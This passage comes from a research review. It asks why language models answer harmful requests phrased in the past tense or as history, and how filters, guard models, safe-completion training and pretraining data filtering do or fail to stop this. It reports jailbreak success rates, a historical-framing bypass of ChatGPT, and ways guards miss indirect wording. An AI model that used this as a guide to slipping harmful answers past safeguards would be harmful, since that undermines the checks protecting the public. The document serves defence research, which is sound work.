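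The closest available evidence comes from Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*. They put the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests to 16 open models in eight grammatical forms, including the past tense, with ten tries each. Each model's attack success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher with the form it was most vulnerable to than with direct instructions.

Their experiment also included the present-tense questions that the 2024 study lacked. When Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gave one answer to each request, it complied with none of the direct instructions, 11 of the present-tense questions, 12 of the future-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense questions. Phrasing the request as a question therefore accounted for most of the increase in this model, and using the past tense added a smaller amount.

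To test whether the models still recognised the harm, Klerings and colleagues computed the models' average activity for harmful and for harmless direct instructions, then used the two averages to classify requests in the other forms as harmful or harmless. Accuracy stayed at around 70% in every form, including the past tense, while the attack success rate varied widely. They conclude that the models still recognise harm when the form changes, and that the failure happens at a later stage.

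Klerings and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request not phrased as a command that it had previously answered. When they strengthened random features instead, the model refused in only about 18% of cases. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests it had answered. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on both how harmful a request is and how much it looks like an instruction. Klerings and colleagues trace this to the wording of the training data.

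This evidence weakly favours the first hypothesis. A classifier that guessed at random would be right half the time, so 70% is a modest result even for direct instructions. Each form had only about 60 test requests, too few to detect a small decline. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in which requests the classifier gets wrong. With 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, it would score 70% by correctly identifying 24 harmful and 18 harmless requests, or 18 harmful and 24 harmless. It would miss twice as many harmful requests in the second case.

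Klerings and colleagues also averaged the activity over all the tokens in a request, so they did not separately measure the two positions where Zhao and colleagues found different signals. Their requests were paraphrases that kept most of the original vocabulary, so words such as "bomb" may have been enough to keep the classifier's accuracy steady. Hazimeh and colleagues trained a classifier on plain requests, and it blocked most past-tense attacks on LLaDA-8B. That classifier may also have relied on such words.

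A more direct test would use an open model that refuses a set of harmful requests but answers historical versions of them. Researchers would compute the harm and refusal directions from the direct requests only, then measure both on the historical versions at the two positions Zhao and colleagues used. They would also need genuine history questions that cover the same topics but can be answered without operational detail.

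If the historical versions that the model answered had a high harm score and a low refusal score, while the genuine history questions scored low on both, the model would be recognising the harm but not refusing. If the historical versions scored as low for harm as the genuine questions, the model would have failed to recognise the harm. If the genuine questions also scored high for harm, the score would be tracking violent topics and could not distinguish between these two explanations. The reversed-question test would provide a check, because a model that recognised the harm in a historical version should still reply "Certainly".

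The measurements should continue into the answer, because the model may not recognise any harm until it begins to write a usable procedure. If so, a low harm score at the end of the question would not necessarily be a mistake.

The result would also help in choosing a defence. A detector such as Latent Guard, or training such as HARC, should work on historical requests if those requests still produce a strong harm signal, but would have little to use if the signal is weak. Chua and colleagues suggest computing the directions from examples that include the difficult kind of request, which here would mean harmful questions about the past.

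## What filters on requests and answers can detect

A filter can stop an answer that the model's refusal training would let through, but historical wording may make a harmful request look harmless to both the filter and the model. How often that happens depends partly on which text the filter checks.

### What each kind of filter sees

An input filter reads the request before the model answers. An output filter reads only the answer, often while the model is still writing it. An exchange classifier reads both the request and the answer.

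Suppose someone asks how workshops in an earlier century made a product, and a full account of the method would still be dangerous today. The input filter checks only the question, and the answer could be a history of the workshops' owners and customers or a working procedure. This would be a dual-use request under OpenAI's rubric. Blocking it would turn away historians, but allowing it leaves the model and any later filter to handle the risk.

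The output filter can check whether the answer contains quantities and steps, so the tense of the question should matter less. But answers often leave out what the question has already said. If the answer refers to the product only as "the material", the output filter might be unable to tell whether it describes making a weapon or a dye.

The exchange classifier can connect "the material" with the product named in the question. It still needs a rule about how much detail is too much. If it runs while the model is writing, it also has to act before the answer is complete, and a historical answer may open with several paragraphs of harmless background.

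### What o1's input filters blocked

The most direct evidence on how historical framing affects filters comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 tests of o1-preview and o1-mini. The models' input filters blocked, on average, 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. The researchers had no access to the filters and did not try to evade them.

An input filter that passes a question about the past has not necessarily made a mistake, because the model might answer it harmlessly. The share of genuine history questions that the filters blocked is missing. If it was also 27%, the filters could not tell harmful questions about the past from harmless ones, but if it was close to zero, they had a limited ability to do so.

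Each request also came in up to 20 rewordings. A filter that blocks 27% of them, the average rate, stops about five of 20 and lets about 15 through. OpenAI has probably changed its filters since 2024, so these figures are evidence of a weakness at that time and don't measure current systems.

### When detection does not stop an answer

A system can detect a harmful request and still answer it. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that tracks software flaws, describes a jailbreak that used historical framing. When the centre's staff reproduced it, ChatGPT removed their prompt and displayed a message that the prompt violated usage policies, but then answered it several times in a row. OpenAI has since mitigated the flaw.

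Some part of ChatGPT had evidently detected the violation, but ChatGPT still answered. CERT/CC does not explain why. The check may have controlled only what appeared on the screen, not the model itself.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar fault in their own system while they were paying outsiders to attack Anthropic's filters. The output filter flagged one participant's harmful text, but a programming error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards, enough for several sentences. Because of this error, the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

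A filter can also flag an answer correctly but too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer where the output filter would have stopped it, then had a language model examine the part a user would already have seen. That part was harmful in 117 cases (1.17% of the attempts). A test that only measures whether the filter eventually flags an answer would count all 117 as successes for the filter.

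### Written rules and the place of history

A filter needs a definition of harmful content. Sharma and colleagues wrote theirs as a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. A helpful-only model then wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreaks. They then added ordinary harmless text and trained two classifiers on the combined data, one for requests and one for answers. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

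The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished. Its training therefore reduces

λ × (error in predicting the next token) + the sum, over every position, of (error in predicting the label from the text so far)

where the label records whether the whole answer is harmful. The first term keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and the constant λ sets how much that counts. The second teaches it to estimate from each partial answer how the full one will turn out. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

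The published example covers chemical weapons. It counts as harmful "any conversation" about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising a Schedule 1 chemical, one on the Chemical Weapons Convention's most tightly controlled list. The rules make no exception for history, so an account of how a state once produced such a chemical is harmful. The harmless list has dozens of everyday topics, from cooking to fireworks, but no category for the history of science or war. The closest entry is "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons".

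The rules therefore distinguish between subjects and levels of detail, not between past and present. Many historical questions fall between vague mentions and instructions. An account of how inspectors uncovered a weapons programme, for example, gives some detail but may mention production without explaining how to do it. The classifier has to infer how to treat such an account from its training examples, few of which may resemble it.

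For some versions of the filters, a model generated harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons and how civilians can protect themselves from them. Sharma and colleagues left these questions out when they trained classifiers on the published rules, because early experiments suggested that they were too close to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. Those classifiers therefore lacked a set of training examples that closely resembled ordinary questions about the history of weapons.

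Harmless examples also help a filter catch harmful requests. Training the classifiers on data generated from the harmless rules, rather than on the general pool alone, improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry, they have to raise the threshold, and more harmful requests then fall below it. By the same reasoning, clearly harmless history in the training data should help a filter catch harmful requests about the past, although the researchers did not test this.

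The harmless list also contains crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting and phishing, because the filter is meant to detect only chemical weapons content. It would therefore let through questions about fraud and hacking, which were among the topics on which past-tense requests worked best in 2024.

The approach worked well within the subject it covered. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none of their reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But that version refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. The later version, trained on the chemical weapons rules, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

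Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. These succeeded about 16% of the time on a helpful-only model and 14% on one with refusal training. An input filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%. The input filter accounted for most of the reduction, but it screened for one narrow kind of danger, and the sample did not specifically test historical framing, which may explain the apparent contrast with the o1 results.

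Filters wrongly flag specialists' questions more often than other users' questions. The later classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. Technical questions from a historian of chemistry may be more like those in GPQA.

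### Judging the answer together with the request

Later testing showed that some answers looked harmless to an output filter but were recognizably harmful when read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, therefore replaced the two separate filters with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with its request. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one.

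The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. An exchange classifier also has more information, which is at least as strong an argument for using one.

The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers divided the work into two stages. In the final system, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity) checks every exchange. It costs almost nothing because the model has already produced that activity. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too, and the system calculates

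final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe can afford many false alarms because a flag at this stage only leads to a closer look.

The probe's training should suit historical answers, which often move from background to detail. Imagine two answers with the same opening, after which one gives a procedure and the other does not. Each has a single label for the whole text, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each position in an answer the weight

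exp(score at that position) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all positions).

Positions with low scores then count for little, so the probe's estimate of harm can stay low through the background and rise when the procedure begins. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not trigger a flag. This matters for histories of war, which contain many such words.

In December 2025, the system ran as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring conversations without intervening. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. In 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got the model to answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, experts outside the paid programme used automated tools and substantial effort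 to find universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version.

These are the strongest published results for any filter discussed here, but they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither Anthropic paper gives a separate result for historical framing. The 0.05% flag rate is also weak evidence of how often the system flags historians' questions. If one query in 10,000 were a legitimate question about the history of these weapons, the system could flag every one of them and still flag only 0.05% of queries overall.

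### Unfamiliar wording

Filters with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard, are called guard models and are easier for outsiders to study. Their published accuracy is often measured on prompts that resemble their training data, so it is a poor guide to how well they handle less familiar requests.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this effect in classifiers trained to detect malicious prompts. In one example, a classifier had a 99.7% chance of scoring a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one when the prompts were new but came from the same datasets as its training data. The chance fell to 91.2% for prompts from datasets not used in training.

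*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones that stated harmful aims less openly. On the new prompts, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and from 51.1% to 24.8% for Llama Guard 3.

The two sets are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its apparent decline came mostly from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. It rarely flagged anything, which helped its accuracy on the public set because so many of those prompts were harmless. Qwen3Guard did get worse, flagging about 90% of the harmful public prompts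 but only between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Young wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so they do not show how often a guard would fail in ordinary use.

### The same request in plainer and softer words

A better test varies the wording of a request but keeps its intent. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) words each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, stating the aim indirectly, directly or bluntly. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, responded to each version eight times. It complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

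Four guard models then classified the requests without seeing any answers. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless requests. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in a blunt version but answered in a softer one.

| Guard model | Flagged when blunt | Flagged when direct | Flagged when indirect | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 321 |
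| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 153 |

The guards performed worst on the wording that most often got harmful answers from the model. When two automated graders judged Gemma's answers against the original requests, both found at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344, which weakens the case for judging indirect requests more mildly.

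Karne concludes that guards treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm, and tested this by changing Qwen3Guard's internal representations of indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Adding the average difference between the representations of blunt and indirect requests, while leaving the text unchanged, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. When the difference was computed only from harmless requests, the share rose to 96%. This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats bluntness as a sign of harm, but Karne did not repeat the intervention on other guards.

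A question about the past usually doesn't state the asker's aim, so guards may well have the same trouble with it. The o1 figures fit this explanation. However, Karne did not vary tense, and a historical question can describe quite explicitly what people did.

Monitors that read the model's internal activity instead of the text did not solve the problem. Three of them, including a version of the Latent Guard detector, missed 259 to 270 of the 344 requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when it compares monitors at equal false alarm rates. Combining monitors also helped little. The best pair missed 108 requests at a false alarm rate of 1.8%, while the best single guard missed 116 at the same rate.

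This seems to conflict with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that a probe and a separate classifier worked considerably better together than either did alone. But their classifiers specialised in a few weapons and processed the answer as well as the request. Karne's monitors processed only the request, so softer wording could make them all fail at once.

### Whether reading the answer helps

If the wording of requests misleads filters, checking what the model produces should help. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) provide some support for this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's next action, such as a payment or a message, before it happens. They reworded the user's instruction in English in six ways and left the action unchanged. Compared with only adding or removing spaces, rewording raised the rate of changed verdicts by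 at most 1.4 percentage points for any general-purpose guard. Translating the instruction into other languages had a larger effect, mainly on smaller guards and those built to check agent actions.

The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts without access to the instruction. The experiment used instructions for tasks in banking, travel and office software, so it does not show how these guards would handle a harmful question about history. An action such as a payment is also easier to judge than an essay that is partly history and partly procedure.

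An answer's wording can also cause a filter to misclassify it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased model answers without changing their meaning and had six guard models score each version. When a guard scored the original answer as clearly safe, a paraphrase changed the verdict in less than 1% of cases. When the original score was in the middle range, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for between 24% and 83% of answers, depending on the guard. An account that mixes history with some operational detail could easily score in the middle range. The test used prompts from a dataset about toxic language, so the exact rates may not apply to answers that describe procedures.

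Training the guards to give every paraphrase the same score reduced these changes in verdict by roughly half or more on average. It worked less well for unfamiliar styles, such as legal or Shakespearean English. With Llama Guard 3 8B, the share of answers confidently rated safe whose verdict changed in those styles rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

Reasoning before deciding may not help a guard handle ambiguous cases. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model with and without written reasoning. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100 on a standard measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When a reasoning guard wrote out new reasoning for the same input, its verdict changed only about 5% of the time, which suggests that the verdict was mostly settled beforehand. Na notes that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from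 reasoning. Historical questions with both harmless and harmful possible answers would be a harder test.

### Training a filter to look past wording

A filter that catches more indirect requests may also block more harmless questions that sound alarming. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard classified only 77.0% of such questions correctly, compared with 94.8% for Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 also missed the most indirect requests in Karne's test, so its higher score may simply reflect that it seldom flags anything.

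Karne tried to reduce both kinds of error by retraining Qwen3Guard, keeping the test requests out of the training data. Before retraining, the guard caught 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised this to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to treat that wording as dangerous. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings cut these false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones.

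The guard's performance depended heavily on the choice of harmless training examples. When Karne trained it on harmful requests in their original wording, plus a standard set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it caught fewer than 4% of the indirect harmful requests. The harmless examples were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. For historical framing, this suggests training filters, like models, on both harmful and harmless questions about the past.

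Even the balanced training raised the share of harmless XSTest questions that the guard flagged from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding harmless requests with alarming words to the training data, and penalising changes to the guard's scores on harmless text, reduced this to 4.8%. These are averages, so the rate for XSTest's questions about historical events could be considerably higher or lower.

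## Limiting the answer or removing the knowledge

A developer can still prevent a harmful answer when neither the model nor its filters detect the harm in a question about the past. Safe-completion training teaches the model to leave out operational detail, however innocent the question looks. Pretraining data filtering removes dangerous material from the model's training text, so the model never learns the detail.

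### Three ways to respond

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. To explain the idea, Yuan and colleagues gave the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a July 4 show or building explosives, and a model that can only comply or refuse has to guess which. Safe-completion training gives the model three options:

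- A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, when policy restricts the content without ruling it out entirely. The model gives high-level help and leaves out operational detail.
- A refusal with redirection, when the model cannot safely meet even part of the request. It briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request along with OpenAI's written policy for that type of harm and an instruction to choose one of the three options. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone, so it has to learn the policy itself. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 in much the same way, except that those models chose only between complying and refusing. OpenAI made a larger change to the second stage, reinforcement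 learning, where it replaced the reward for refusing correctly with one that depends on the content of the answer.

### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

Two graders score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal clearly and offering something useful instead. The model's reward is

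helpfulness × safety.

Suppose someone asks how a wartime government produced a poison gas. With invented scores, three possible answers might fare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full account, including quantities and steps | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An account of who ran the programme, why, and what it led to, without operational detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

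The model gets the highest reward when it tells the history and leaves out the recipe. If OpenAI added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the full account would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely discourage the model from giving the recipe. Multiplying also penalises small leaks, so an account that scores 0.8 for helpfulness but reveals enough detail to halve its safety score gets only 0.4.

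All of this depends on the safety grader. If it gave the full account a safety score of 0.8 because the text read like scholarship, that answer would earn 0.8 and beat the safer one. Training would teach the model to include the recipe whenever the subject was historical. Safe-completion training therefore still depends on recognising harm, but in the answer, where quantities and steps are at least visible, rather than in the question.

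### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. One pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in much besides their safety training. The other pair was two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them to refuse or to give safe completions. The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, collected four answers to each request from every model, and had a reasoning model grade the answers.

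GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points more often on openly malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was also safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest, so the new training probably explains part of GPT-5's improvement.

The results for biology are harder to attribute to safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 requests related to biological risks, some of them harmless. GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, however, the safe-completion model only matched the refusal-trained one on safety, though it was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale and its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Other differences between o3 and GPT-5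 may explain why GPT-5 gave unsafe answers about biology less often.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, although they had not seen OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The best-supported benefit of safe-completion training is therefore more useful answers at about the same level of safety, which is what historians need when they ask about sensitive subjects.

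OpenAI published no separate results for historical requests, and later evidence suggests the training did not solve the problem. In Said and Sani's audit, GPT-5.1 was much less safe on questions about the past than on direct requests. OpenAI presumably trained GPT-5.1 the same way as GPT-5, and a model that judged only the content of its answer should not have been so sensitive to tense. The safety grader may have been too lenient with historical detail. The audit's judge may also have applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's threshold of meaningful facilitation.

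### The same task with a different purpose

A model that limits its answers well should adjust them when the user's apparent purpose changes, but should not change them much when only the wording does. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) tests this with 805 requests in 115 sets. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request for help with the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use request.

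The researchers count a model as safe on a set only if it answers all three versions safely. This can reveal failures that an average hides. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 240 of the 300 requests in 100 sets, for an average safety of 80%. If the 60 unsafe answers all fall in the same 20 sets, the model is safe on 80% of sets. If they fall in 60 different sets, it is safe on only 40%. Among the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on a larger number of sets.

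Small changes in wording often affected whether an answer was safe. Models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53% of cases and unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. None of the paraphrases was about the past, but a model whose answers vary this much is unlikely to be consistent when a request is set in another century.

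The type of task also mattered. Models were most consistently safe when asked for a plan or procedure, and much less so when asked for an explanation or help with troubleshooting. This is discouraging because historical questions are usually requests for explanations, and some amount to troubleshooting.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted answers to the dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave.

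| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the requested topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Outright refusals made up the other 2%. High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, apparently because a general account can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests and direct answers to milder ones, so this difference doesn't prove that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous. Still, the result shows that leaving out the steps is not enough to make an answer safe.

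If asked about a poison gas programme, a model might give a high-level outline of how production worked, or it might switch to a safer task and explain in detail how inspectors uncovered the programme. The second answer is probably safer, but it would not tell a historian why production kept failing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It keeps the model's refusals and steers its internal activity so that they include explanations and constructive alternatives. This would make refusals more pleasant to read, but would not necessarily give the historian more information about the programme.

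To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked it how to respond to them. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had apparently not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given neither the first time. But the question invites a model to think about safety, so GPT-5.4 may have noticed a risk it had missed earlier.

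The test's absolute figures are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its harm ratings for dual-use answers differed from the average of four human annotators by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, almost always in the same direction. A single annotator differed from the other three by 0.56 points. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and also had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. These problems affect the ranking more than the finding that nearly all models are inconsistent.

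### Filtering the training text

A model cannot reveal a procedure it never learned, whatever tense the question is in. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing documents on the subject before pretraining.

The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on dangerous biology. Documents that contain fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training text. The rest can go to a small classifier, which separates those that cover dangerous topics from those that cover only general biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

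The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For one model, they removed every document containing two or more listed terms. For another, they did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the final stage, when models are trained on a smaller selection of better text. The classifier let them keep about half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed at that stage.

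The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

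| Filtering | Options shown | Options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept roughly half of the original model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because the options gave hints. Their general ability hardly changed. But these were small models that scored modestly even without filtering, and multiple-choice questions test facts rather than the ability to carry out a procedure.

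### Retraining the model or looking up the answer

The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that changes the internal activity that dangerous text produces, so that the model can no longer use it. The two worked about equally well in ordinary tests.

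Further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the new text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge from Wikipedia, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of papers on biological threats, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods withstood. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights, much as refusal training does, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

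This kind of resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, but it is cheap to overcome in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be a bigger obstacle than computing, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

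An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked them with and without the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Models with circuit breaking did much worse, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. However, no combination of the two resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

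This is a serious limitation for historical requests. If a user pastes in a page from an old manual, or a chatbot finds one with a search tool, a filtered model may be able to explain it and put it into modern terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the page with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is only partly reassuring, given how much models helped novices with computer-based biology problems.

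### Removing passages instead of documents

Filtering has become more precise since 2025. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and passages and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced them with a placeholder that the model did not learn to predict.

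Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. Removing passages left their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, no better at this than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

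Their passage removal was also harder to reverse than unlearning. They compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to respond to text on the unwanted subject with random internal activity. For the largest models, restoring medical ability took about 13 times as much training text after passage removal as after RMU.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and also suppressed their medical knowledge. At regular points during pretraining, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical passages. A model with a billion weights trained this way then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

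Results are less encouraging for protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. These models are small and the sequences were readily available, so the cost may be a poor guide to the largest language models. Still, the result suggests that filtering offers weak protection when the missing data is easy to get.

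### Whether a model must know what it refuses

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that removing knowledge makes a model worse at deciding what to refuse, because dangerous and harmless questions in a field such as virology share most of their vocabulary and concepts. They kept the dangerous material and placed a special marker before each dangerous sentence during additional pretraining. They then trained the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker for the public.

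On a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, this cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. Average accuracy on harmless questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same questions cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9% but also reduced accuracy on the harmless questions to 47.9%, largely because the model refused many of them.

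Unlearning with RMU had a different side effect. When the models had to write out their answers, the RMU model almost never refused dangerous questions and mostly answered them incorrectly. But incorrect answers can still be unsafe. Judges found usable detail, such as conditions or quantities, in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers, compared with 6.9% for the marker method.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the dangerous answers in the training data were correct. Models that had kept more dangerous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. But even the best version refused 30.1% of harmless questions about virology, a neighbouring subject, when it had to write out its answers.

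Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one with medical passages filtered from its training data refused about twice as many of them as an unfiltered model did, and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Rathi and Radford's model only had to separate medicine from everything else, which it could do by detecting that a subject was unfamiliar. It was worse than an unfiltered model at telling one area of medicine from another. Lee and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones within the same field.

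Historical questions usually require the second kind of distinction. Questions about the politics of a germ warfare programme and about its production methods may use the same names, places and scientific terms. A model that knows little about the programme could refuse both or answer both badly. The marker method may handle them better, but it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so the method suits only models that a company keeps on its own servers. A jailbreak might still reach that knowledge, and Lee and colleagues did not report a test with historical framing.

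### What filtering removes from history

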